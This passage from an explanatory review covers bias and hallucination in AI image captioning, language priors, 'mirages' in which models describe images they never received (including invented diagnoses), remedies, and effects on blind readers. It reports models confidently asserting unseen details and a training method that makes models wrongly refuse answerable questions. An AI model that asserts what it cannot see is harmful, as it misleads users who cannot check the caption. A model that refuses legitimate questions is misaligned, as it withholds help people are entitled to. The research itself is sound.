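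Hirota and colleagues measured gender errors, LIC and CHAIR. They also compared the share of visible objects that captions mention in photographs of men and in photographs of women, and averaged the difference over the object categories. The table shows how many points each score changed from the training captions to the captions that BLIP wrote after training on them.

| Training captions | Gender error | LIC | Gap in objects mentioned | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
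|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | +3.1 | +5.5 | +0.8 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| CapsFusion | +2.8 | +5.1 | +1.2 | +3.7 | +2.2 |
| FuseCap | +1.6 | +3.0 | +6.4 | +4.0 | +2.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | +0.9 | −3.1 | +5.6 | +0.8 | +1.2 |

For the three enriched collections, 14 of the 15 scores became worse. The study reports an average increase of 30.9% in gender bias and 59.5% in hallucination, but gives no formula for either figure. The hallucination figure matches the mean relative increase in CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, which rose by 21% for ShareGPT4V, 58% for FuseCap and 100% for CapsFusion. The bias figure is harder to reproduce. The closest match is the gap in objects mentioned, which rose by about 31%, from an average of 14.1 points in the three collections to 18.5 in BLIP's captions. The same calculation for LIC gives 15%, so the average increase in bias depends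 strongly on the measure.

Relative increases also make small changes look large. CapsFusion's 100% increase is a rise from 2.2% to 4.4%, while ShareGPT4V's 21% increase starts from 5.7%.

On four of the five measures, the scores rose most when BLIP had learned from human captions (the first row of the table). A captioning model adds errors of its own whatever it learns from, so the rise for enriched captions is not by itself evidence of a harmful cycle. The exception is the gap in objects mentioned, which grew much more after training on the FuseCap and ShareGPT4V captions.

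The comparison with human captions is also uneven, because human captions score zero on LIC and CHAIR by construction. If an annotator guessed that a blurred shape was a handbag, CHAIR would not count the guess as an error. The human captions are probably better than the enriched ones, but the zero scores exaggerate the difference.

Caption length explains part of the remaining difference. ShareGPT4V captions are about ten times as long as CapsFusion captions, and the share of captions with an invented object (CHAIRs) is six times as high. The share of mentioned objects that are invented (CHAIRi) is less sensitive to length, but it is still 2.6 times as high (5.7% versus 2.2%). Length therefore does not account for all of the additional errors.

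Hirota and colleagues also report a linear relationship between LIC and the share of visible objects that captions mention, which explains 99% of the variation in LIC. But the fit uses only four caption collections, and they form two pairs. COCO and CapsFusion captions mention 43% and 45% of the objects, and FuseCap and ShareGPT4V captions mention 59% and 62%. Almost any measure that separates the two pairs would give a close fit. The collections also differ in caption length, in the models that produced them and in whether they started from human captions, so the study cannot show that greater detail causes the bias.

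BLIP's captions after training are the better evidence that enriched captions pass on their faults. CHAIRi was 3.1% after training on human captions, compared with 4.4% for CapsFusion, 6.3% for FuseCap and 6.9% for ShareGPT4V. Gender errors were also more frequent with each enriched collection (3.4% to 4.8%) than with human captions (3.1%). These results cover one round of training with one model. No one has tested whether the errors would keep growing if BLIP's captions were used to train another model, and that model's captions to train a third. Hirota and colleagues suggest having people review the captions during enrichment, which could remove such errors before training but would give up some of the savings from automatic captions.

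*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a later audit of captions that models write for web images, is more reassuring. It compared generated captions of people with the original alt text. Crime-related words appeared nearly three times as often in captions of men as in captions of women, but they were rare. The generated captions were also more positive in tone than the alt text, partly because they were longer. The audit concludes that the model's own effect is not pronounced and that the captions are safe overall, but acknowledges that the model's bias is hard to separate from bias in the data. Tone and crime words are a narrow test that would miss an invented suit or a man on a couch.

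Captions can also influence a model without training, when they serve as examples in a prompt. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, the gender of the people in the examples affected captions and pronouns. It made almost no difference when the models answered questions about images, where the gap between the error rates for men and women changed by at most 1.8 points. The researchers suggest that examples shift the bias only when the task calls for gendered language, which is consistent with the idea that one gendered word influences another.

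The usual quality scores did not reflect these shifts. Across all six models and every choice of examples, the largest range in CLIPScore, which rates how well a caption matches its image, was 0.67 points. A developer who used this score to filter model-written captions before training would therefore probably keep many with the wrong gender.

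## How far current vision-language models still rely on the wording

Vision-language models have a much stronger language prior than the captioning models of 2018, but they also have better image encoders and far more training on images. Researchers have tested whether the language prior or the image has more influence by giving models captions with a gap, pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, and questions about pictures the models never received. Only some of these tests involve captions, and results for questions may not hold for captions, because a model writing a caption supplies most of the wording itself instead of responding to someone else's.

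### Filling a gap in a caption

The gap-filling experiment by Fang and colleagues comes closest to captioning. Five models from three families filled the gap in 2,839 captions, first from the text alone and then with the image. The models also received the words after the gap, which a model writing its own caption does not have.

To measure the language prior, the researchers take the word that the model chose without the image and compare its probability with that of the correct word:

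prior score = p(chosen word | text) / [p(chosen word | text) + p(correct word | text)]

In an invented example, "volleyball" has a probability of 0.60 based on the text alone, and the correct word, "soccer", has a probability of 0.15. The score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.8. A score of 0.5 means that the two words are equally likely without the image, and a score near 1 means that the wrong word is far more likely.

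For the second measure, coverage, annotators listed the details in each picture that help identify the missing word. Coverage is the share of these details that the caption already mentions, so a caption that mentions four out of five has a coverage of 0.8. The researchers used logistic regression, which relates measurements to a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate how the two measures are associated with a correct final word.

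| Model | Coefficient for coverage | Coefficient for prior score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.41 | −1.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.21 | −1.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.08 | −1.61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 1.17 | −3.01 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 1.08 | −3.71 |

Each coefficient is the change in the log odds of a correct word when the measure rises by 1. If the researchers did not rescale the prior score, an increase from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the odds by 0.45 for Qwen2.5-VL and by 0.16 for the larger LLaVA-OneVision. That would lower a 90% success rate to 80% for Qwen2.5-VL and to 58% for LLaVA-OneVision.

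The coefficients may overstate the influence of the prior. All five models were given the same captions, so the set probably includes some that a model completes correctly from the text alone. Those captions are easy, and they score exactly 0.5 because the chosen word and the correct word are the same, so they could account for part of the negative coefficients.

Fang and colleagues divide the task into four stages to find out where the errors arise, and test the first three with yes-or-no questions. The stages are for sorting errors, and the researchers do not claim that models follow them in order. In the beach photograph described earlier, the women are playing soccer while some men play volleyball, so the misleading word names something in the picture. The last column of the table shows how much better four models answered, on average, when the image had corrected their first guess than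 when they had kept the wrong word.

| Stage | Questions about the beach photograph | Correct answer | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding the visual evidence | Is soccer being played? | Yes | 9.8 points |
| 2. Linking it to the right people | Are the women playing soccer? Are the men playing volleyball? | Yes | 10.7 points |
| 3. Rejecting the misleading cue | Are the women playing volleyball? Are the men playing soccer? | No | 33.7 points |
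| 4. Deciding | (The model completes the caption) | – | – |

All four models showed the pattern described earlier for Gemma 3 4B. They usually recognised the right activity even when they kept the wrong word, but they had trouble rejecting the false pairing. These results don't show that the language prior is the cause, because a model that detects both games without reliably linking each one to the right people would make the same errors for visual reasons.

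A stricter test uses only the cases in which a model answered all of these questions correctly. There were 1,655 such cases across the five models, and the model still completed the caption wrongly in 117 of them (7%). The error rate was 7.8% when the prior score was at least 0.99 and 4.9% when it was lower. All five models had a higher error rate in the high-score group, though some of the counts are tiny. The smaller LLaVA-OneVision had the largest difference, with 10 errors in 99 high-score cases and 1 in 43 lower-score cases.

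Fang and colleagues also changed the wording while keeping the picture the same. One caption, with its last word missing, described a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman was "holding up to her", and a Qwen model filled in "nose". When the phrase became "holding in front of her", the prior for "nose" fell from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model wrote "face". They made 100 such pairs for each model. They kept only pairs in which the new wording weakened the prior but left coverage and the answers to the stage questions unchanged. The examples show that a model can recognise what is visible and still write the expected word, but because of this selection they do not show how often it happens.

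The researchers also report that larger models override a misleading expectation more often. Gemma 3 12B answered all the stage questions correctly in 935 cases, while Gemma 3 4B did so in 193. But the coefficients for the prior score were no closer to zero in the larger models, so larger models seem to use the image better while still being influenced by the text.

### Familiar things with a detail changed

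A model can also be biased toward a detail that the subject normally has. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with altered pictures of well-known things, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes, and neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The five models in the main test were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

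All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the answer expected for the usual version. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2%. The overall average includes optical illusions, where guessing yes or no is right half the time. Without them, the average would be 11.4%.

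The models could have answered from memory on the unaltered pictures, so their perfect score there does not show that they can count. Some evidence suggests that the information they needed was available. A simple classifier could determine the number of legs from the vectors of image encoders with 95% accuracy, although this test must have used other models, because it requires access to internals that the five main models do not offer. Removing the background also raised the five models' accuracy to 38% and lowered the share of expected answers to 35%.

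The errors do not all come from language. The question about legs does not name the animal, so a model has to recognise a chicken before it can expect two legs. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points, which suggests that words contribute. But the models were also only 22% accurate on grids of shapes or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. Vo and colleagues invented these grids for the test, so the models could not have learned the patterns from text. More than half of the wrong counts fitted the surrounding cells, which suggests that a regular pattern in a picture can mislead a model much as a common phrase does.

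On some of the questions, as the models reasoned for longer, their accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell. When o4-mini had tools for cropping and enlarging the pictures, it used them for only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy improved by 1.9 points. The newer models GPT-5 and Grok-4 made similar errors. People working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%.

All of these results come from question answering. Captions rarely give the number of legs on a chicken, so this error would seldom appear in them. The same weakness matters more for details that captions do mention, such as the tie usually worn with a suit.

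### Correcting the model while it writes

Some remedies act while the model is writing and need no retraining. One of them, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), computes the next-word probabilities twice, once with the clear image and once with a copy distorted by noise. The probabilities for the noisy copy indicate which words the model would favour with little help from the picture. In its usual form, the method gives each word the score

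score = (1 + α) × log p(word | clear image) − α × log p(word | noisy image)

where α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1, this ranks the words by the square of the first probability divided by the second. As an invented example, suppose that "suit" has a probability of 0.5 with the clear image and 0.7 with the noisy one, while "jacket" has 0.4 and 0.1. The results are 0.25 / 0.7 = 0.36 for "suit" and 0.16 / 0.1 = 1.6 for "jacket", so the model now writes "jacket".

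The division can also favour absurd words. A word with a probability of 0.001 for the clear image and 0.0000001 for the noisy one would score 10, higher than both garments. VCD therefore considers only words that have a fairly high probability with the clear image. Sun and colleagues note that VCD's settings need careful tuning to balance reducing false details against keeping the text fluent. They propose a classifier that compares the model's internal vectors with and without the image and flags words likely to be false.

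In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) change the image vectors instead of the word probabilities. They argue that training makes these vectors too similar to text vectors, so general language patterns obscure fine visual details.

1. Convert captions from the model's training data into text vectors.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vectors vary most.
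3. Remove the part of each image vector that lies along the top few directions.

If v is an image vector, m the average text vector and k₁, k₂ and so on the chosen directions, the new vector is

v′ = v − Σᵢ ((v − m) · kᵢ) kᵢ

After this step, all image vectors have the same value along each chosen direction, so those directions can no longer distinguish one part of a picture from another. Saini and colleagues found nearly the same top directions in several text datasets, which fits their view that the directions carry general features of language. With those directions removed, a simple classifier could identify COCO's 80 kinds of object more accurately from the vectors. This shows that the removed part had been obscuring visual information, but that part could reflect some technical property that all text vectors share rather than a language prior.

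The next table compares both remedies on captions by the share of mentioned objects that are invented (CHAIRi), the share of captions that contain an invented object (CHAIRs), and the share of real objects mentioned.

| Model and method | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | 10.40% | 35.24% | 67.10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VCD | 8.75% | 33.10% | 60.95% |
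| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, component removal | 8.20% | 29.80% | 67.48% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary | 15.80% | 52.80% | 77.90% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD | 15.42% | 51.60% | 77.44% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, component removal | 12.99% | 45.60% | 75.11% |

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VCD and component removal reduced invented objects by similar amounts, but with VCD the share of real objects that captions mentioned also fell by 6 points. This may be because VCD lowers the score of any word that is also likely with the noisy image, including "fork" when there really is a fork beside the plate. Component removal did not cause this drop on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On LLaVA-1.5-7B it caused a drop of 2.8 points, but it also reduced invented objects much more than VCD did. The comparison comes from the paper that proposed component removal, so an independent test would be useful.

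Saini and colleagues also selected photographs with a dining table but without the things that often appear with one, such as people, cups and bottles. Component removal reduced false mentions of these things by more than half on average. Rohrbach and colleagues had found this kind of error in the captioning models of 2018. CHAIR does not cover clothing, so none of these figures show whether either method would correct an invented suit.

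Developers can also remove the components during further training. Saini and colleagues did this with captions of satellite images and of photographs that contain text. They scored the results with CLAIR, which uses a language model to compare a caption with human-written ones. In all four comparisons, the scores were 1.65 to 3.5 points higher than after ordinary training on the same data.

### Describing an image that the model never received

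The errors described so far in this section were all mistakes about a real image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, studied what happens when there is no image at all. They coined the term "mirage" for cases where the model answers as if it had an image, even if the answer happens to be correct. By their definition, a hallucination occurs when the model does have something to describe but adds or changes details.

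Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions on 20 subjects and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When the researchers asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

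How often models describe a missing image depends heavily on the wording of the request. With a common instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence, most models produced these mirages for 90% to 100% of the questions. In the companies' chat applications, the models noticed a missing image more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed this advantage.

The method for counting mirages may also inflate the figures. GPT-5 judged the answers and counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Ahmed and colleagues later had a smaller model judge answers about blank or unrelated images, using the same instructions. People agreed with slightly fewer than half of its "mirage" verdicts. Answers about unrelated images are harder to judge than answers given without an image, so the original figures are probably more reliable than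 this result suggests.

In one test, Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that a medical image was attached, although none was, and asked it to describe the image and give a diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five kinds of image, including chest X-rays and photographs of moles. Diseases, taken together, were more common in the answers than normal findings and refusals. A model asked for an ordinary caption after a failed upload might similarly describe a typical photograph, but the researchers did not test this.

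Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six standard tests without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy, partly through lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that is right 80% of the time with images and guesses at random without them would still keep 62.5% of its accuracy. But the wording of test questions can also contain many clues. The researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

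To obtain questions that require the image, the researchers removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without it. This eliminated about three quarters of the questions in each of three tests. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% or so expected from random guessing among the five options. The filter had apparently kept many questions whose wording leads models to a wrong answer. These questions are useful for studying misleading wording, but scores on them would understate a model's general ability to use images.

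### Mirages in newer models

Asadi and colleagues tested models from 2025. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, on 19,004 inputs. A quarter of the inputs paired a question with the right image. The rest used a black image, an unrelated image of the same kind (such as a different X-ray), or an unrelated image of another kind.

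Depending on the model, 57.3% to 75.0% of all inputs led to an answer that the model should have withheld. The highest possible rate was 75%, because a quarter of the inputs had the right image. The model with the lowest rate still answered 76% of the questions it should have declined. These figures are not comparable with the 60% found by Asadi and colleagues, because most of the inputs included some image, but they show that the problem persisted in models released in 2026.

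Miah and colleagues' remedy checks each input without changing the model. It uses CLIP, a separate model that compares images with text, to measure how well the question matches parts of the image at successive layers. When the image is related to the question, the match tends to strengthen in the later layers. This check alone reduced wrongly permitted answers to 7.5% of all inputs, or 10% of those without the right image. Combining it with other signals, including the model's own judgement of the image, reduced them to between 5.9% and 7.2% of all inputs. The method is less suited to captions, because a request to describe an image matches almost any picture.

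### What internal activations reveal

A mirage is easy to identify when there is no image, but it is much harder to tell whether a model has ignored an image it did receive. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of an ignored image in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the input and its answer.

The researchers labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and non-mirage-like if the model, without the image, had pointed out that something was missing. They then reworded each question several times and collected pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels. They used a probe, a simple classifier, to try to predict the label from the model's activations with the image present.

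On radiology questions, where guessing would give 50%, the probe of the model's activations was right 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A classifier that used only the words of the answers reached 62% and 59%, so the activations contained some information that the wording did not. On another set of medical questions, the probe's advantage for Ovis was slight, at 68% compared with 67% for the classifier.

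A different probe used the change in activations when the researchers added the image, and it scored 97% and 96% on the radiology questions. These high scores are weaker evidence because the labels also come from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image. The researchers found no sign of mirages in the image encoder. This was inevitable for the paired questions, since both questions in a pair have the same image and the encoder processes only the image.

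Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two kinds of mirage. In one, the model ignores the image and answers from the text, while in the other it forms a false internal picture and answers as if that picture were real. They base this partly on how much a question raises the probability of the correct answer compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis, questions from a general expert test raised the logarithm of this probability by 1.20 on average, while the radiology questions lowered it by 0.41. Because the wording of the radiology questions offered so little help, the researchers suspect that the model answered them from a false internal picture.

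They present this as a hypothesis, and the labels limit what it can explain, because a model can give the same answer twice either by ignoring the image or by guessing correctly the first time and using the image the second time. If the distinction also applies to captions, a false "suit" could come from the preceding words or from a mistaken internal representation of the man, and reducing the influence of the words would correct only the first kind.

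### Teaching models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues showed that ordinary training does little to make models use the image when the words predict the answer. They also developed a two-stage remedy called TIDE.

1. **Comparing images.** The model receives a question with the right image and four wrong ones. The loss is low if the vector for the question is closer to the vector for the right image than to the others. This stage trains only the projector between the image encoder and the language model.
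2. **Learning to decline.** Each question appears with the right image, a black image, an unrelated image of the same kind and an unrelated image of another kind. The model learns to answer in the first case and to decline in the other three. This stage trains a small set of additional parameters in the language model.

The researchers trained 15 versions of ten models. The models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and unrelated images before training and for 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. The table shows the averages for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random starting point.

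| Input | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated image of another kind | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Unrelated image of the same kind | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Unrelated images of the same kind remained difficult, because the model has to recognise, for example, that an X-ray is not the one the question is about. The method also made the model wrongly refuse questions that came with the right image, at rates from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most wrongful refusals. One run of InternVL3-8B refused 44.3% of these questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can adjust the balance between mirages and wrongful refusals after training. In one Qwen run, making the first word of a refusal less probable lowered wrongful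 refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, with mirages at 10.3%.

Ahmed and colleagues consider a loss that rewards a model for giving the correct answer a higher probability with the right image than with wrong images. They prove that no model that ignores the image can minimise the sum of this loss and the ordinary one, as long as the image adds some information. The theorem does not cover TIDE's first stage, which uses a different loss that compares the question with the images and does not involve the answer. When the researchers trained a model with the loss from the theorem, mirages stayed near their original level.

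The second stage appears to account for most of the reduction in mirages. The first stage alone raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%. In a smaller test, the second stage alone reduced the rate to 6.1%, almost the same as the 6.0% for both stages together, and wrongful refusals were 22.2% rather than 29.2%. The choice of training examples also mattered. A model trained to decline only black images still produced mirages for 92% of unrelated images. Training a model to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image left the overall mirage rate at 77%.

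The training that reduced mirages did not clearly reduce errors about real images. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on what a picture shows, the trained model scored 56.7% and the original 56.2%, a difference that chance could explain. Model size affects the two problems differently. Before TIDE, the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL was 45.0% for the version with 7 billion parameters and 28.1% for the one with 72 billion. But Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral tended to give the expected answer about altered pictures more often than smaller ones. Larger models may be better at detecting a missing image but rely more on prior knowledge, such as how many legs a chicken usually has, when there is an image.

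TIDE's results all come from question answering, and its training would need to change for captions. TIDE teaches a model either to answer or to decline the whole request, but a useful caption leaves out a garment that is hard to identify, or uses a vaguer word for it, and still describes the rest of the picture. Blurring the correct image raised the share of questions that the trained model declined from 29% to 63%, so the model does respond to weaker evidence, but it doesn't give the part of the answer that the image still supports.

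## What wrong descriptions do to the people described and to blind readers

Blind readers usually have only the caption, so they can't check it against the photograph, as sighted readers can, and notice that the man described as wearing a suit is not wearing one. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) reports that describing images for blind people is by far the most commonly mentioned use of captioning systems. Wrong captions can also harm the people in the photographs, who may never learn what a model wrote about them.

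### How far blind readers trust wrong captions

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues gave six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with captions from a Microsoft service. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out important information, and four were completely wrong. The researchers told the participants beforehand that a computer had written the captions and that some would be wrong.

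The participants still tended to trust the captions. When a caption did not fit its tweet, they usually looked for an explanation that connected the two. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people "may say our best days are behind us" and that they should be proved wrong. The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a trick on a skateboard, with a warning that the program was not confident. One participant reasoned that the skateboarder must be an older man. She had said that she asks her daughter to check photographs before sharing them, but she would probably have shared this one as a picture of a skateboarder.

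The researchers then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Each person received ten tweets with captions, and the groups differed in how the captions expressed confidence. Some captions emphasised the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's…") and others the chance of being wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). Half the groups received percentages and half received phrases such as "I'm really confident".

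Four of the captions clashed with their tweets, and all four were at least partly wrong. People rated their trust in these captions at 1.8 out of 3 when the wording emphasised error and 2.0 when it emphasised correctness. They also rated the captions less helpful for understanding the image when the wording emphasised error (3.4 out of 5, compared with 3.8). Percentages and phrases worked about equally well. The effect is small, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four ratings as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

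Wording that expressed doubt did not protect readers from wrong but plausible captions. One caption described the image in a supermarket's tweet about summer food as "a plate of food with broccoli", but the photograph showed pasta with pesto and basil. Another described two otters as a bear swimming. The researchers counted both among the captions that fitted their tweets, and people found this group more helpful when the wording emphasised error (4.0 compared with 3.8). Language priors tend to produce errors of this kind, and a reader who judges a caption by whether it makes sense relies on much the same associations that the model learned.

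The confidence scores could also be wrong. The Microsoft service described an alligator on a golf course as a horse standing in a lush green field, with 98% confidence. For the group that received verbal warnings about error, the phrase "There's no way I'm wrong about this" replaced the score.

### How blind users look for errors now

Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visual Perception*, interviewed 14 users of Be My AI, an app that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models to describe photographs for blind people. The app sometimes invented details or got a person's age or gender wrong. Users compared its descriptions with sounds and their memory of a place, relied on their own judgement, or asked a sighted person. Sounds and memory help in a familiar room, but they don't reveal what a stranger in an online photograph is wearing.

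Blind users' photographs are often harder for models than those in standard tests. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people and tested four models on 1,859 photographs of household products that blind people had taken. The best model, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of the products in photographs without quality problems. Its accuracy fell to 75% when a photograph was blurred, rotated or badly framed, and to 69% when it had several such problems. Poor photographs give the language prior more influence, as explained earlier, which may account for some of the drop, but the study does not separate this cause from others. Survey respondents most often encountered missing information, such as a brand name or ingredients, rather than invented details.

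One way to find errors without seeing the image is to compare several descriptions of it. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested this with 15 blind and low-vision people and nine difficult images. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described every image three times. For each image, participants received a single description, a list of all nine descriptions, or a summary of where they agreed and disagreed. Participants then pointed out claims that seemed unreliable.

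| What participants received | Claims flagged per image | False claims correctly flagged (total) | Rated reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 7 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 42 | 4.76 |
| Summary of agreements and disagreements | 2.62 | 63 | 3.93 |

These figures do not show what share of the errors people found. Nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, so people had more to flag. The ratings are easier to interpret. People trusted a single description most, even though they had the least information to judge it by.

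When people had one description, they most often doubted a claim because of a lack of detail (13 of the 24 flagged claims). This could mislead them, because the longer captions discussed earlier contained more invented objects. When they had several descriptions, they relied almost entirely on contradictions, which can't reveal a mistake that all the models make. If every model adds a suit after the words "a man in a", their agreement makes the suit more believable.

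*Misfitting With AI* (2024) points out that many tools for explaining computer vision, such as heat maps, rely on sight. Touch may work better for blind readers. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes an earlier system, ImageExplorer, in which blind participants explored an image by touch and became more sceptical of AI errors than when they had only captions.

*Evaluating and Complementing Vision-to-Language Technology for People who are Blind* (Salisbury and Morris, 2018) found that captions often misled users so badly that even talking to a sighted assistant could not correct the misunderstanding.

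### Captions of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people

To find out whether captions differ by skin colour, Zhao and colleagues had three online workers rate each person in their COCO images on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). They grouped types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker, which gave 10,969 images with a clear label. Most of the workers were white, but workers from different racial groups disagreed no more than workers from the same group.

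Captions can differ just because the photographs differ. In COCO, darker-skinned people appear more often outdoors and with vehicles, and lighter-skinned people more often indoors and with furniture. So for some tests, the researchers covered the people, paired photographs with similar surroundings, and kept the 876 images in the closest pairs.

The table shows how much higher CIDEr was for lighter-skinned people across all labelled images. The last two columns use the paired images and show how well two classifiers could tell from a caption which group the person belonged to. A score of 50 is no better than guessing. One classifier used which of 100 common words appeared in the caption, and the other used a numerical summary of the whole sentence's meaning.

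| Captions | CIDEr gap | Groups told apart by common words | Groups told apart by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 61.8 | 68.9 |
| FC | −0.8 | 65.9 | 55.8 |
| Att2In | 2.7 | 62.8 | 55.3 |
| DiscCap | 0.6 | 63.0 | 52.2 |
| Transformer | 3.2 | 66.0 | 54.2 |
| AoA | 1.9 | 68.0 | 56.3 |
| OSCAR | 3.0 | 64.4 | 54.0 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that bias appears to be increasing, because the three newer models (the last three rows) show larger differences overall. The evidence is weak. The average score for common words rises from 63.9 to 66.1, but the margins of error for single models reach 4.2 points, and OSCAR scores lower than the older FC. The researchers suggest that OSCAR's additional training data may have helped. SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in captions, showed no noticeable gap for any model, so the captions apparently identified the main content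 about equally well for both groups.

Human captions were slightly more positive about lighter-skinned people than about darker-skinned people, with sentiment scores of 0.073 and 0.059 on a scale from −1 to 1. The models did not increase this gap, mainly because their captions were more neutral.

The researchers estimate that COCO's annotators rarely mentioned race explicitly, but did so more often for people who appeared Black (0.54%) than for those who appeared white (0.03%). Among the models, only Transformer used racial or cultural terms. It did so in 14 captions, and for ten of those images, no human caption contained such a term. It described one person as "Indian" and another as "Mexican", although neither word applied.

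In the LIC test for skin colour by Hirota and colleagues, human captions scored 26.0 to 27.6, barely above 25, the score for captions with no clues to skin colour. The captions of all nine models scored higher, at 31.3 to 35.2. The models' captions contained much stronger clues to gender, with an average score of 47.0 compared with 33.7 for skin colour.

These results seem to conflict with the test of meaning in the table, where human captions revealed more than the models' did. This may be because Hirota and colleagues did not pair similar photographs. If a model describes streets and living rooms in stock phrases, its captions could make the groups easier to tell apart even if it describes similar scenes the same way for each group. Aligning the vocabularies may also have removed clues from the human captions.

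### False details, selective details and other harms

A difference in wording is not necessarily harmful, and two captions with the same number of errors can do very different harm. Wang and colleagues distinguish five kinds of harm to the people described:

- **Denying self-identification:** assigning people an identity without their consent.
- **Reifying groups:** treating the link between certain visible features and a social group as natural, when it depends on history and culture.
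- **Stereotyping:** repeating oversimplified beliefs that support social hierarchies.
- **Erasing:** failing to recognise people, attributes or objects associated with a group.
- **Demeaning:** presenting a group as lower in status or less deserving of respect.

They tested VinVL, a successor to OSCAR, on 17,360 COCO images. To find false details that might reflect stereotypes, they looked for words that the image did not support and ranked them partly by their link with a group:

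link = P(group and word) − P(group) × P(word)

The link is 0 if the word is equally common in every group. Suppose that 30% of images show women and 2% of captions mention a bikini. With no link, 0.6% of images would both show a woman and have a caption that mentions a bikini. If the actual figure is 1.5%, the link is the difference, 0.009, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.005.

VinVL described a surfer whose clothes were not visible as "a woman in a bikini", and a person in a T-shirt and shorts as a woman in a black dress. It also added beer to captions about men and wine to captions about women. In all, 65% of its captions contained a word that the labels did not support. Wang and colleagues call this figure an upper bound, because many of the labels were incomplete and many of the words had nothing to do with stereotypes.

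A caption can also be selective without being false. VinVL mentioned a tie 32% of the time when a man in the foreground wore one, but only 7.5% of the time when a woman did. Each caption may be accurate, so CHAIR would not detect the difference, but together the captions make ties seem more exclusively male than they are in the photographs.

After adjusting for the size and position of objects, 23 types of object, including ties, differed statistically significantly between men and women. The researchers examined up to 500 types, and at the usual 5% threshold about 25 of 500 would pass by chance. The large gap for ties is therefore more convincing than the number of differences.

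The researchers searched the captions for four known forms of demeaning language: calling Black men boys, calling women girls, wrongly describing a Black person as having a weapon, and calling Black people animals. They found 27 cases in VinVL's captions for COCO and 178 in the human-written captions, mostly women called girls. People had written five captions per image and VinVL one, which probably explains much of the difference.

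Even one wrong description can be serious. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2015 report in *The Wall Street Journal* that Google had mistakenly tagged Black people as gorillas. In an accuracy score, this would count the same as any other wrong label. Wang and colleagues suggest that a system could require more confidence before it mentions an animal in a photograph that also shows people.

Leaving a person out of a caption can be demeaning too. VinVL omitted darker-skinned people 1.1 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, but the difference was within the margin of error.

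### Bias in models that decline questions about people

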